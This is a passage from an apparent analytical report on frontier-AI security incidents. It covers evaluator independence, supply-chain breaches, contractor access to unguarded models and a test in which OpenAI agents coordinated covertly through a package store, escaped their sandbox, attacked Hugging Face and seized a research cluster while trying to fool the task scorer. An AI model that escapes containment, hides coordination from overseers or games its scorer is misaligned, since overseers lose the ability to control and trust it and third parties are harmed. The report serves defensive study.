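Other conditions of the test also affected what it measured.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
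|---|---|
| No security staff watching or responding | Makes an attack on a real company look easier |
| Hacking safeguards switched off | Overstates what ordinary customers can do, but suits the question of what a thief with the weights could do |
| No internet access | Probably understates ability, since the models could not look anything up |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: there are fewer ways in, but also less to search |

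AISI disclosed the mistake. In the next version of the range, it plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. A tester can guard against this kind of error by logging in from the model's starting position before the first run and listing every system within reach.

AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The head start weakens that support a little, because a model can earn the rating by carrying out a new attack from beginning to end. The error probably changed little, since OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra the rating in September. The misconfiguration could have done more harm if it had blocked routes that should have been open. AISI might then have reported a failed attempt days before the launch, which would have been falsely reassuring.

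### The terms evaluators accept

Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements, and the lab often has a say over what they publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing, and they define its findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

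Such terms restrict an evaluator most before release, when a public warning would be most useful. An evaluator who thought a model too dangerous to release could tell the lab, but would need its permission to tell anyone else. METR pointed to a similar limit in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR changed no conclusions because of the check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

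Anthropic had even broader power over two METR reviews in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages that it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. METR's only redaction was to rephrase one minor point about how the model's training had changed.

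METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anyone deciding whether to release a model does not yet have that kind of evidence.

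The other review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the company's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer.

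Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and months of public use. Anthropic again had a veto and again let METR publish, this time with no redactions.

### Independence and access

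An evaluator who depends on a lab for access, and sometimes for money, may be reluctant to offend it. Even without using a veto, a lab can decline to invite a critic back. METR's two reviews suggest that this pressure does not always silence criticism. Anthropic also allowed METR to announce that each review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had never been published. But outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator softened a sentence to stay on good terms with a lab, or which critics a lab never invited.

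Defenders of cooperation reply that outsiders see too little without a lab's help. METR's reviews support them, because METR learned things it could not have found by testing through a public service. Anthropic told METR about the unanswered survey question. It also disclosed that an automated check for training environments that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that one of its sabotage experiments used a flawed method. For another project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test the software that monitors its AI agents (METR, 2026).

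METR dropped or downgraded some objections after seeing private information that readers cannot check, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's candour.

The defenders are right that evaluators need access, but this does not justify giving the lab a veto. A lab can show an evaluator its internal systems and review the report only to remove genuine secrets, which is the arrangement METR says it wants. The evaluator can then tell readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Foundation or government funding could reduce the financial pressure, though the lab would still control access.

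A lab can also decide not to have a review, unless it has a binding duty to admit auditors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the Trust had not requested one, and urged it to do so next time.

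## 2025 to July 2026: software suppliers as a way in and a way out

Labs, labelling firms and evaluators all run software written by other people, much of it by people they have no contract with. Developers build programs out of packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Packages often need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. A developer who chooses ten packages that each need ten more may end up relying on up to 110 suppliers. Each package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that loaded it, so a package that only formats dates may be able to read the program's passwords.

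Build tools can do even more harm. A build pipeline is an automated series of steps that assembles a program, tests it, scans it for known flaws and publishes it. The pipeline holds the keys needed to publish, and any tool that runs inside it may be able to read them. A fourth party that writes such a tool can therefore do as much damage as a vendor the lab has vetted for months. Analytics services carry a different risk because they store information about the lab's users on their own computers.

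### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's customers manage their access to its API. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), attackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems in November 2025 and exported customer data. Mixpanel noticed the breach on November 8 or 9 (accounts differ) and told OpenAI that it was investigating. It gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on November 25, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

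OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what may have leaked: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites and account numbers. The attackers did not get chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or identity documents. OpenAI at first described the victims as API users, but in December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API site.

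OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its requirements for them. Dropping Mixpanel was probably easy, since a lab's models work just as well without an analytics service.

The breach did little harm to AI safety. Criminals can learn from the stolen list who uses OpenAI's API and how to reach them, and OpenAI warned its customers to expect phishing. A successful phishing email could yield a customer's API key, but an ordinary key gives access only to models with their usual safeguards. OpenAI could have limited the loss by withholding names and email addresses, which are rarely needed to measure how people use a website. It is more worrying that about 16 days passed before OpenAI received the stolen data. If the data had included keys to a restricted model, the thieves could have used them throughout that time.

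### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack that reached a supplier of training data to several labs in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Developers often run it inside their build pipelines. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated systems and took a powerful access token. Trivy's team disclosed the intrusion on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19, the intruders used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

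The intruders also moved 76 of the 77 existing version labels on one Trivy component to harmful code. Developers request a version by its label and trust the publisher to keep that label on the same code, so a pipeline could fetch the harmful code even if its owner had not updated anything. The code collected passwords and keys and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Pinning the component by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, would have protected them, because a developer who does this gets either exactly the code they approved or an error.

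Trivy's team discovered the attack in about three hours, though one component remained dangerous for about 12 hours. On March 22 the intruders returned and published two more harmful versions, so the second clean-up had also missed something. Aqua found no sign of harm to its paid product. It builds that product on separate systems and adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

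The attackers used the stolen credentials to reach LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services from many companies. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how they think this happened. Their pipeline ran Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM. The keys also never expired, so they still worked when the thieves used them. Changing any one of these three things would probably have stopped the attack.

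The attackers uploaded two harmful versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on March 24. FutureSearch, a company that was an outside user, first reported the problem and describes how it did so in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

A popular package can be downloaded many times in 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, which averages nearly 90,000 downloads every 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because many of those downloads would have been automatic requests for an older version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers who ran the company's official server image were safe because it pins the versions of its components. Some of the people at risk had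 never chosen LiteLLM, because another program they installed had fetched it.

Aqua published guidance for Trivy's users on March 20, four days before the attack on LiteLLM. If the thieves had already taken LiteLLM's keys by then, LiteLLM could have stopped them by replacing the keys in those four days. But it would first have needed to know that its pipeline had run the harmful scanner, which requires a record of every tool the pipeline uses.

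### What Mercor lost

Mercor, a labelling firm whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then disclosed its own breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, separates what the company confirmed from what others claimed. A separate group, people whose data Mercor held, filed the lawsuit.

| Who | Statement |
|---|---|
| Mercor | It was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, had acted promptly to contain the incident, and had brought in outside investigators |
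| Lapsus$, an extortion group | It took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records |
| Plaintiff in a lawsuit filed on April 1 | Poor security at Mercor exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud |

Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the extortion group. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that someone took data from Mercor, but not how much, and an extortion group has reason to exaggerate the amount. The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found that about four terabytes had been exposed, but the article attributes the detailed breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims.

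It is also uncertain who has the data. Although claims were made in Lapsus$'s name, GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes evidence pointing to TeamPCP, the group linked to the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. Security researchers think the two groups may be working together.

After the breach, Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources in a WIRED story reposted as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it checked whether its private training data had leaked, and that it told reporters the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its exposure in the first days, though GRC Report lists it among the labs reviewing theirs. A pause limits future losses but does not recover the data already taken. Continuing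 is reasonable only if the lab can confirm that the intruders no longer have access, which is difficult from outside Mercor.

Most of the reported losses, such as identity documents, recorded interviews and rules for labelling data, harm workers' privacy or the labs' business rather than safety. But a criminal with a contractor's identity documents could try to get a login by impersonating that contractor.

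Four other kinds of loss would matter for safety:

- Working passwords or keys could let an outsider use a model that the lab offers only to selected people.
- Permission to change files could let an attacker corrupt training data before delivery. The poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that a few hundred or a thousand bad examples can be enough.
- Private test questions and scoring rules could end up on public web pages and then in a later model's training data, which would make that model's test results unreliable.
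- Details of a lab's systems could show an intruder where to look. People later used information from the Mercor leak to help find a restricted model.

Neither Mercor nor the labs reported any tampering with training data. This is only mildly reassuring, because intruders who copy files can usually change them too, and a lab can rule out tampering only by comparing the data it received with a record the intruders could not edit. The breach also showed the risk of concentration, since one supplier held confidential work for several competing labs.

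### How OpenAI's models got out

In July 2026, a supplier's product failed and gave models under test a way out to the internet. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

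The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but models often need to install packages. OpenAI therefore let them connect to Artifactory, a JFrog product that downloads packages from public registries and stores copies. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines and described it as the only outside connection the test allowed (OpenAI, 2026). Because Artifactory had to reach both the sandboxes and the internet, a flaw in it could let a model get from a sandbox to the internet.

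OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe what happened. In the table, "agents" are copies of the models, each working on its own task.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Left notes for one another in Artifactory during training, then used it to reach the internet | A team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
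| June 26 to 27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory through an unknown flaw | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Rebuilt it, removed a shared login, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed testing |
| July 8 to 9 | Reached the internet again through a different unknown flaw | Had not yet noticed |
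| July 10 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models | Had not yet noticed |
| July 19 to 21 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed, stopped the test, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The agents ran commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

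Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

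Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed. The agents had quickly found a way to work out the hidden text without doing the task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while exploring what it could do. A boundary therefore has to hold even when a model isn't trying to attack anyone, because an ordinary test can lead it to look for a way out.

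The independent review did not cover the boundary. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and agreed to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the review, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI limited the review to July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The public account of why containment failed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI and JFrog.

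### Why a quick repair was not enough

JFrog released a fix to all its customers. It updated its cloud service, but customers who ran their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version themselves. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security, and says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

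That is an impressive response, but the dates are a reason not to rely on it for containment. OpenAI blocked the first flaw and reported it on July 6, restarted the tests on July 7, and lost containment again on July 8 through a second flaw. A patch fixes only the flaws that someone has found, and hundreds of capable agents looking for another may find one within a day. JFrog itself added in August that such agents require extra layers of defence.

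In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that took control of the machine running its sandbox on July 9 and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls, another barrier, blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, which had permission to connect. The two barriers shared this weak point. If two barriers each have a one in 20 chance of failing during a test, and they fail independently, the model escapes about once in 400 tests. If both make an exception for the same product, and that product has a one in 20 chance of failing, the model escapes about once in 20 tests.

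Many test jobs shared an Artifactory login that allowed uploads as well as downloads, and the agents used it to leave their first notes without exploiting any flaw. Giving each job its own read-only login would have removed that route, although the agents later found another that needed no login.

Artifactory also became a way into OpenAI. In mid-July, agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted test program with one they controlled, much as the attackers had done to Trivy's users in March. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the replacement. After a lab lets models reach its package store, it should treat everything in the store as suspect.

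JFrog is responsible for the flaws in its product, but OpenAI chose to make it part of its boundary and missed several chances to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises those missed warnings. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because OpenAI has since improved the software with the incident in mind.

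### What suppliers must do and what a lab can check

A lab can check some of a software supplier's work automatically, but every check has a gap.

| Supplier's duty | What a lab can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign every release | The signature, before installing | An intruder adds harmful code before the supplier signs it, as at SolarWinds |
| Never change a published version | The code's hash, against the one the lab approved | The approved version was already harmful |
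| Give publishing keys a short life and keep them away from other tools | Build settings, which free projects often publish, or an auditor's evidence | An old key survives in a place nobody recorded, as at Trivy |
| Report breaches quickly | The deadline in the contract, and the supplier's speed in a drill | The supplier has not noticed the breach |
| Repair flaws quickly | How long past repairs took | An attacker finds a flaw before anyone reports it |

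LiteLLM has adopted several of these practices. Dholakia and Jaff are dividing its pipeline into four isolated parts and moving to short-lived publishing keys, and the company now signs its server images. If users had checked signatures in March, they could have rejected the harmful packages, because the attackers uploaded them outside LiteLLM's official pipeline. This protection works only if attackers who steal the publishing keys can't also get the signing key.

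Pinning protects a lab from a bad update but also keeps it on an old version, which may have flaws like those in Nvidia's container software. LiteLLM's solution is to wait before adopting new versions. A one-day delay would have avoided LiteLLM's own harmful release and the first harmful versions of Trivy, but not the SolarWinds update, which went unnoticed for months. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, in which someone reads the changes before installing them. Waiting also fails if every customer does it and nobody examines the new version in the meantime, because the harmful code will still be there when the delay ends.

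A lab has to work through its vendors to manage fourth parties. Anthropic or OpenAI could not have inspected LiteLLM's pipeline as it was used at Mercor, but they could have required Mercor to keep a list of its software and a record of when each version ran. A lab can test this with a drill in which it names a specific version of a package and times how long the vendor takes to say whether and where it used that version. A good vendor should be able to answer the same day. The lab can also limit the damage by having the vendor delete work after delivery and by keeping its own record of each batch's hash.

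Containment needs a stricter rule, because no supplier can promise that its product has no unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and now requires high-risk work to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. A lab can check such a design by giving its own testers full control of the package service and seeing what they can reach. If they can reach the internet, containment still depends on that service alone.

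The lab could also copy approved packages into the test environment, then cut the package service off from the internet. Some models would then lack a tool they needed, and their scores might understate their ability. For a model that can find unknown flaws, an understated score is usually a smaller risk than an open connection. If containment fails anyway, the lab should not resume testing until it has a barrier that does not depend on the product it has just repaired.

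## May 2025 to April 2026: contractors with access to restricted models

A vendor can expose a lab's material without any flaw in its software. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that the labelling firm Scale AI kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters found 85 of these documents, totalling thousands of pages. Some had a client's "confidential" marking, and some listed contractors' email addresses. Strangers could also edit some of them. Scale blocked public sharing from the systems it manages and began an investigation. Business Insider reported no sign of a breach.

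Open links are a quick way to brief thousands of freelancers who come and go. Most of what they exposed was commercially sensitive and made no model more dangerous. The editable documents were more worrying, because a stranger could have changed the training signal by changing a line of the instructions. Scale could have prevented this by making each reader sign in under their own name. Labelling firms also decide who can use a lab's unreleased models, and carelessness with that access does more harm than carelessness with documents.

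### Why contractors need a live model

Workers who rank stored answers need only the text. But labs also want judgements about the model they are currently training, because a reward model trained on an older model's answers may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. In open-ended tasks, workers therefore talk to the current model live and continue the conversation from whichever answer they prefer, which lets the lab see how the model behaves after many turns.

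Red-teamers, who do adversarial testing, often need more access. Like outside evaluators, they learn little about the model itself if a classifier blocks their questions, and the lab gets no example to train on. Labs therefore turn off blocking for some of this work. The red-teamers' job is then to ask a less protected model for dangerous information, so an attacker among them would appear to be doing the job well.

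Contractors get access to a restricted model by being hired, without having to pass the lab's own checks and classifiers as ordinary customers do. When a lab leaves vetting to the vendor, the vendor's recruiters decide who can use the model, so careless interviewing can be as damaging as a weak password.

### Eleven months without biological safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. On August 14, 2026, it disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that these classifiers had blocked nothing on its human-feedback vendors' platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the report's figures of about 50,000 people with access and about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with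 the models.

The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking on any traffic that carried it, as well as the record of what the classifiers had detected, so no reviewer received an alert.

In May 2025, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate safeguards, but on the vendors' platforms a single flag both disabled the classifiers and withheld their warnings from everyone downstream. Anthropic had also left the vendors to vet users. Many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to the report. CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two weapons categories and covers people with limited resources who try to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have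 got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

Anthropic could have found the fault on the first day by logging in as a vendor's worker and sending a harmless test message that the classifier was set to block. Counting the flags on each platform would also have revealed it. Red-teamers were deliberately asking for harmful biological content, so months without a single flag should have looked wrong.

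### What the later review can show

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read 92 of them.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
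| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Neither | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning the information could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Because staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group, chance played no part in that result. For the red-teaming group it did. If a share p of those transcripts were harmful, the chance that 30 random picks would miss all of them is roughly:

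(1 − p)^30

If about 9.5% of the transcripts were harmful, a sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of containing none. A clean sample of 30 therefore rules out only rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. Adjusting for the group's small size of 378, it could have included as many as 34 harmful transcripts, and there would still have been a 5% chance that the sample contained none of them.

The true number may well be zero. But Anthropic had identified red-teaming as a job that would suit an attacker, and it read only a sample of the transcripts in that group. One person could read the other 348 in about 58 hours, at ten minutes each.

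Even a careful reader may struggle to tell whether a red-teamer is asking forbidden questions for work or because they want the answers for themselves. Comparing each conversation with the worker's assignment would help. A red-teamer has usually finished the job once the model answers a forbidden question, so a worker who keeps asking for more practical detail deserves a closer look.

The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 detected harmful conversations, since staff never saw the ones it missed. Suppose it detects a share r of them, each independently of the others, and that staff read and recognise every one it detects. If there were n harmful conversations, the chance that it missed them all is (1 − r)^n. The table gives the largest n for which the review would still have at least a 5% chance of finding none.

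| Share of harmful conversations the model catches | Harmful conversations that could all go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If the model is good at finding harmful transcripts, its review is strong evidence. A lab can measure r, the share it finds, by hiding known harmful transcripts among ordinary ones. If the model found 95 out of 100, the true share would probably be between 89% and 98%, but only for transcripts like the planted ones. Someone with training in biology could make each question sound innocent, and the model might find a far smaller share of that person's harmful transcripts. The assumption of independence fails here too, because if the model misses a way of asking once, it will probably miss it every time. If the model judged only what people typed, it would also have had trouble catching a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous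 answer.

### Why Anthropic thinks harm very unlikely

According to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave two reasons besides the review. Most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic believes real help towards a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the second reason on his blog, thezvi. He accepts that extended use is more dangerous than a single exchange, but he thinks an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case one good answer could help a lot.

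Workers averaged 2,660 exchanges each, so one could also have spread a project over many short conversations. Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic defends keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. It wants to compare requests over time because the steps towards a biological weapon may each look harmless alone. A review that judges transcripts one by one could miss such a project for the same reason. Anthropic could reduce this risk by grouping the transcripts by worker and reading the full history of anyone who returned to biology without having been assigned it.

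People do attempt this kind of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic could act because it had noticed the activity, but on the vendors' platforms the flag had removed the usual means of detecting such use.

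Anthropic is still probably right that the gap led to no attack. Few people try to make such weapons, and those who do also need materials and laboratory skill that no chatbot can provide. But these reasons don't depend on the transcript review. The review adds less confidence than one might expect from 133 million checked exchanges, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many harmful conversations its flagging model would miss.

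The gap also led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the gap was open, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The report based that rating partly on the manual vetting of users exempted from the classifiers. In August, Anthropic admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised the February rating to "low".

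Neither label has a number attached, so the change can't be converted into a probability. Anthropic's broader conclusion is more informative, as it now thinks similar faults are more likely to exist without its knowledge. The August report contains one example from inside the company. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor started agents that ran without permission checks on a sensitive cluster, and Anthropic found out only because an agent deleted a large number of jobs. Mowshowitz mainly objects that such mistakes last so long and affect so much traffic before anyone notices.

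Outside reviewers have not filled this gap. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only that section of the August report and is based on the report's text alone. To check the biological review, outside reviewers would need access to the transcripts, or at least to a test of the flagging model.

Anthropic disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gap, may not have looked, or may have chosen not to disclose what they found.

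### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to sell openly. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software first. Fortune had already learned about the secret model from a database that Anthropic had left open to the public.

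Bloomberg first reported the unauthorised access. According to a retelling in *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, the users belonged to a private channel for tracking unreleased AI models on the chat service Discord. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group worked out the model's online location from Anthropic's web address format, then got in using authorised contractors' accounts and API keys. Enterprise Security Tech reports that they also used information from the Mercor breach and reached the model on the day Anthropic introduced it to partners. A source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to "play around with new models, not wreak havoc". Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

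Four months later, the August Risk Report described contractors who had obtained an API key. It did not obviously tell the same story.

| | Bloomberg's account, as others retold it | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Members of a Discord group, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | Worked out the model's address; used authorised contractors' accounts and keys | Exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key |
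| Where | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment, separate from the service customers use |
| When | From the day partners received the model | Access open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two of them |
| How Anthropic learned | A report of unauthorised access | A tip from outside in April |

The Risk Report and the press coverage probably describe the same event. The model, month, vendor setting and outside warning all match. The length of time also matches, since Mythos Preview reached partners in early April and the press reported the access about two weeks later. The contractors in the Risk Report could have obtained the key that the Discord group then used.

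Two differences make it unclear whether the accounts describe the same incident. One involves exploiting a flaw to get a key and the other borrowing a colleague's login, though a person could do both. The Risk Report, as The Next Web and the security blogger summarise it, also mentions only contractors, while most of the Discord group apparently were not contractors. If there was one incident, the summaries leave out the more alarming part, which is that access spread to people no vendor had hired. If there were two, contractors' access to the same model failed twice within weeks. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to count one incident than to treat the two accounts as separate evidence.

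Accounts also differ on what work the contractor did. The Risk Report places the people involved at labelling vendors. Bloomberg's account, as retold above, mentions only "an Anthropic contractor". IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), advice from a security research firm, draws lessons for outside testing, hosting and integration, which would fit an evaluator or a technical supplier better than a labeller. The contractor's role matters for prevention because an evaluator may need a model with exceptional hacking ability to measure that ability. Few labelling tasks require such a model, and a labeller should never have had access to it.

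Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the company's core network. Mythos Preview had by then been exposed for about two weeks, so the 90 minutes were less than half a percent of the total exposure. An alert whenever a worker used a model outside their assignment could have shortened the exposure far more than a faster repair.

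The classifier gap made the incident worse, because while the contractors had access to Mythos Preview, the biological classifiers were not blocking anything on that route either. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and worries more about distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Anthropic counts about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided they measurably improve the other model. A program with a working key could collect that many in two weeks by starting a conversation every two minutes.

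Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case was illicit distillation, and the report's overview does not connect it with the contractors. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and could include only activity its investigators had found.

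Lindner, an outside security expert, concluded in Fortune that if a Discord group could get in, America's adversaries probably already had. The group's access shows that a capable intelligence service could probably have used the same route, but it is not evidence that one did.

### Matching checks to access

Screening 50,000 people thoroughly would be slow and expensive, and most of them don't need it. It is cheaper to reduce the number who have dangerous access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one worker in 100,000 would misuse an unprotected model. Among 50,000 workers, the chance of at least one such person is:

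1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 39%

If only 500 of the workers can use the model without the classifier, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But this calculation assumes the workers are a random sample, which isn't true if an attacker deliberately applies for a red-teaming job. Those 500 workers therefore need much stricter checks than the larger group.

| What the worker can reach | Reasonable checks | Limits on use |
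|---|---|---|
| Stored answers only | Proof of identity | No connection to a model |
| A live model with classifiers on | Proof of identity, repeated at login; work history | Only the assigned model |
| A live model with a classifier off | References and professional background; the lab approves each person itself | One subject, for a fixed period |
| A model the lab has restricted because of its abilities | The checks the lab uses for its own staff with the same access | Named people, on machines the lab can inspect |

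The vendor can handle the first two rows, with the lab auditing a sample of its files. The lab should decide the other two itself, because the vendor earns money by filling places quickly and bears little of the harm if it chooses badly. A résumé and a skills test are almost no evidence of intent. References, a verifiable career and an interview about why someone wants to work on dangerous biology are better evidence, but a patient attacker with a real degree could pass all of them. Screening therefore has to be combined with limits on what each person can do.

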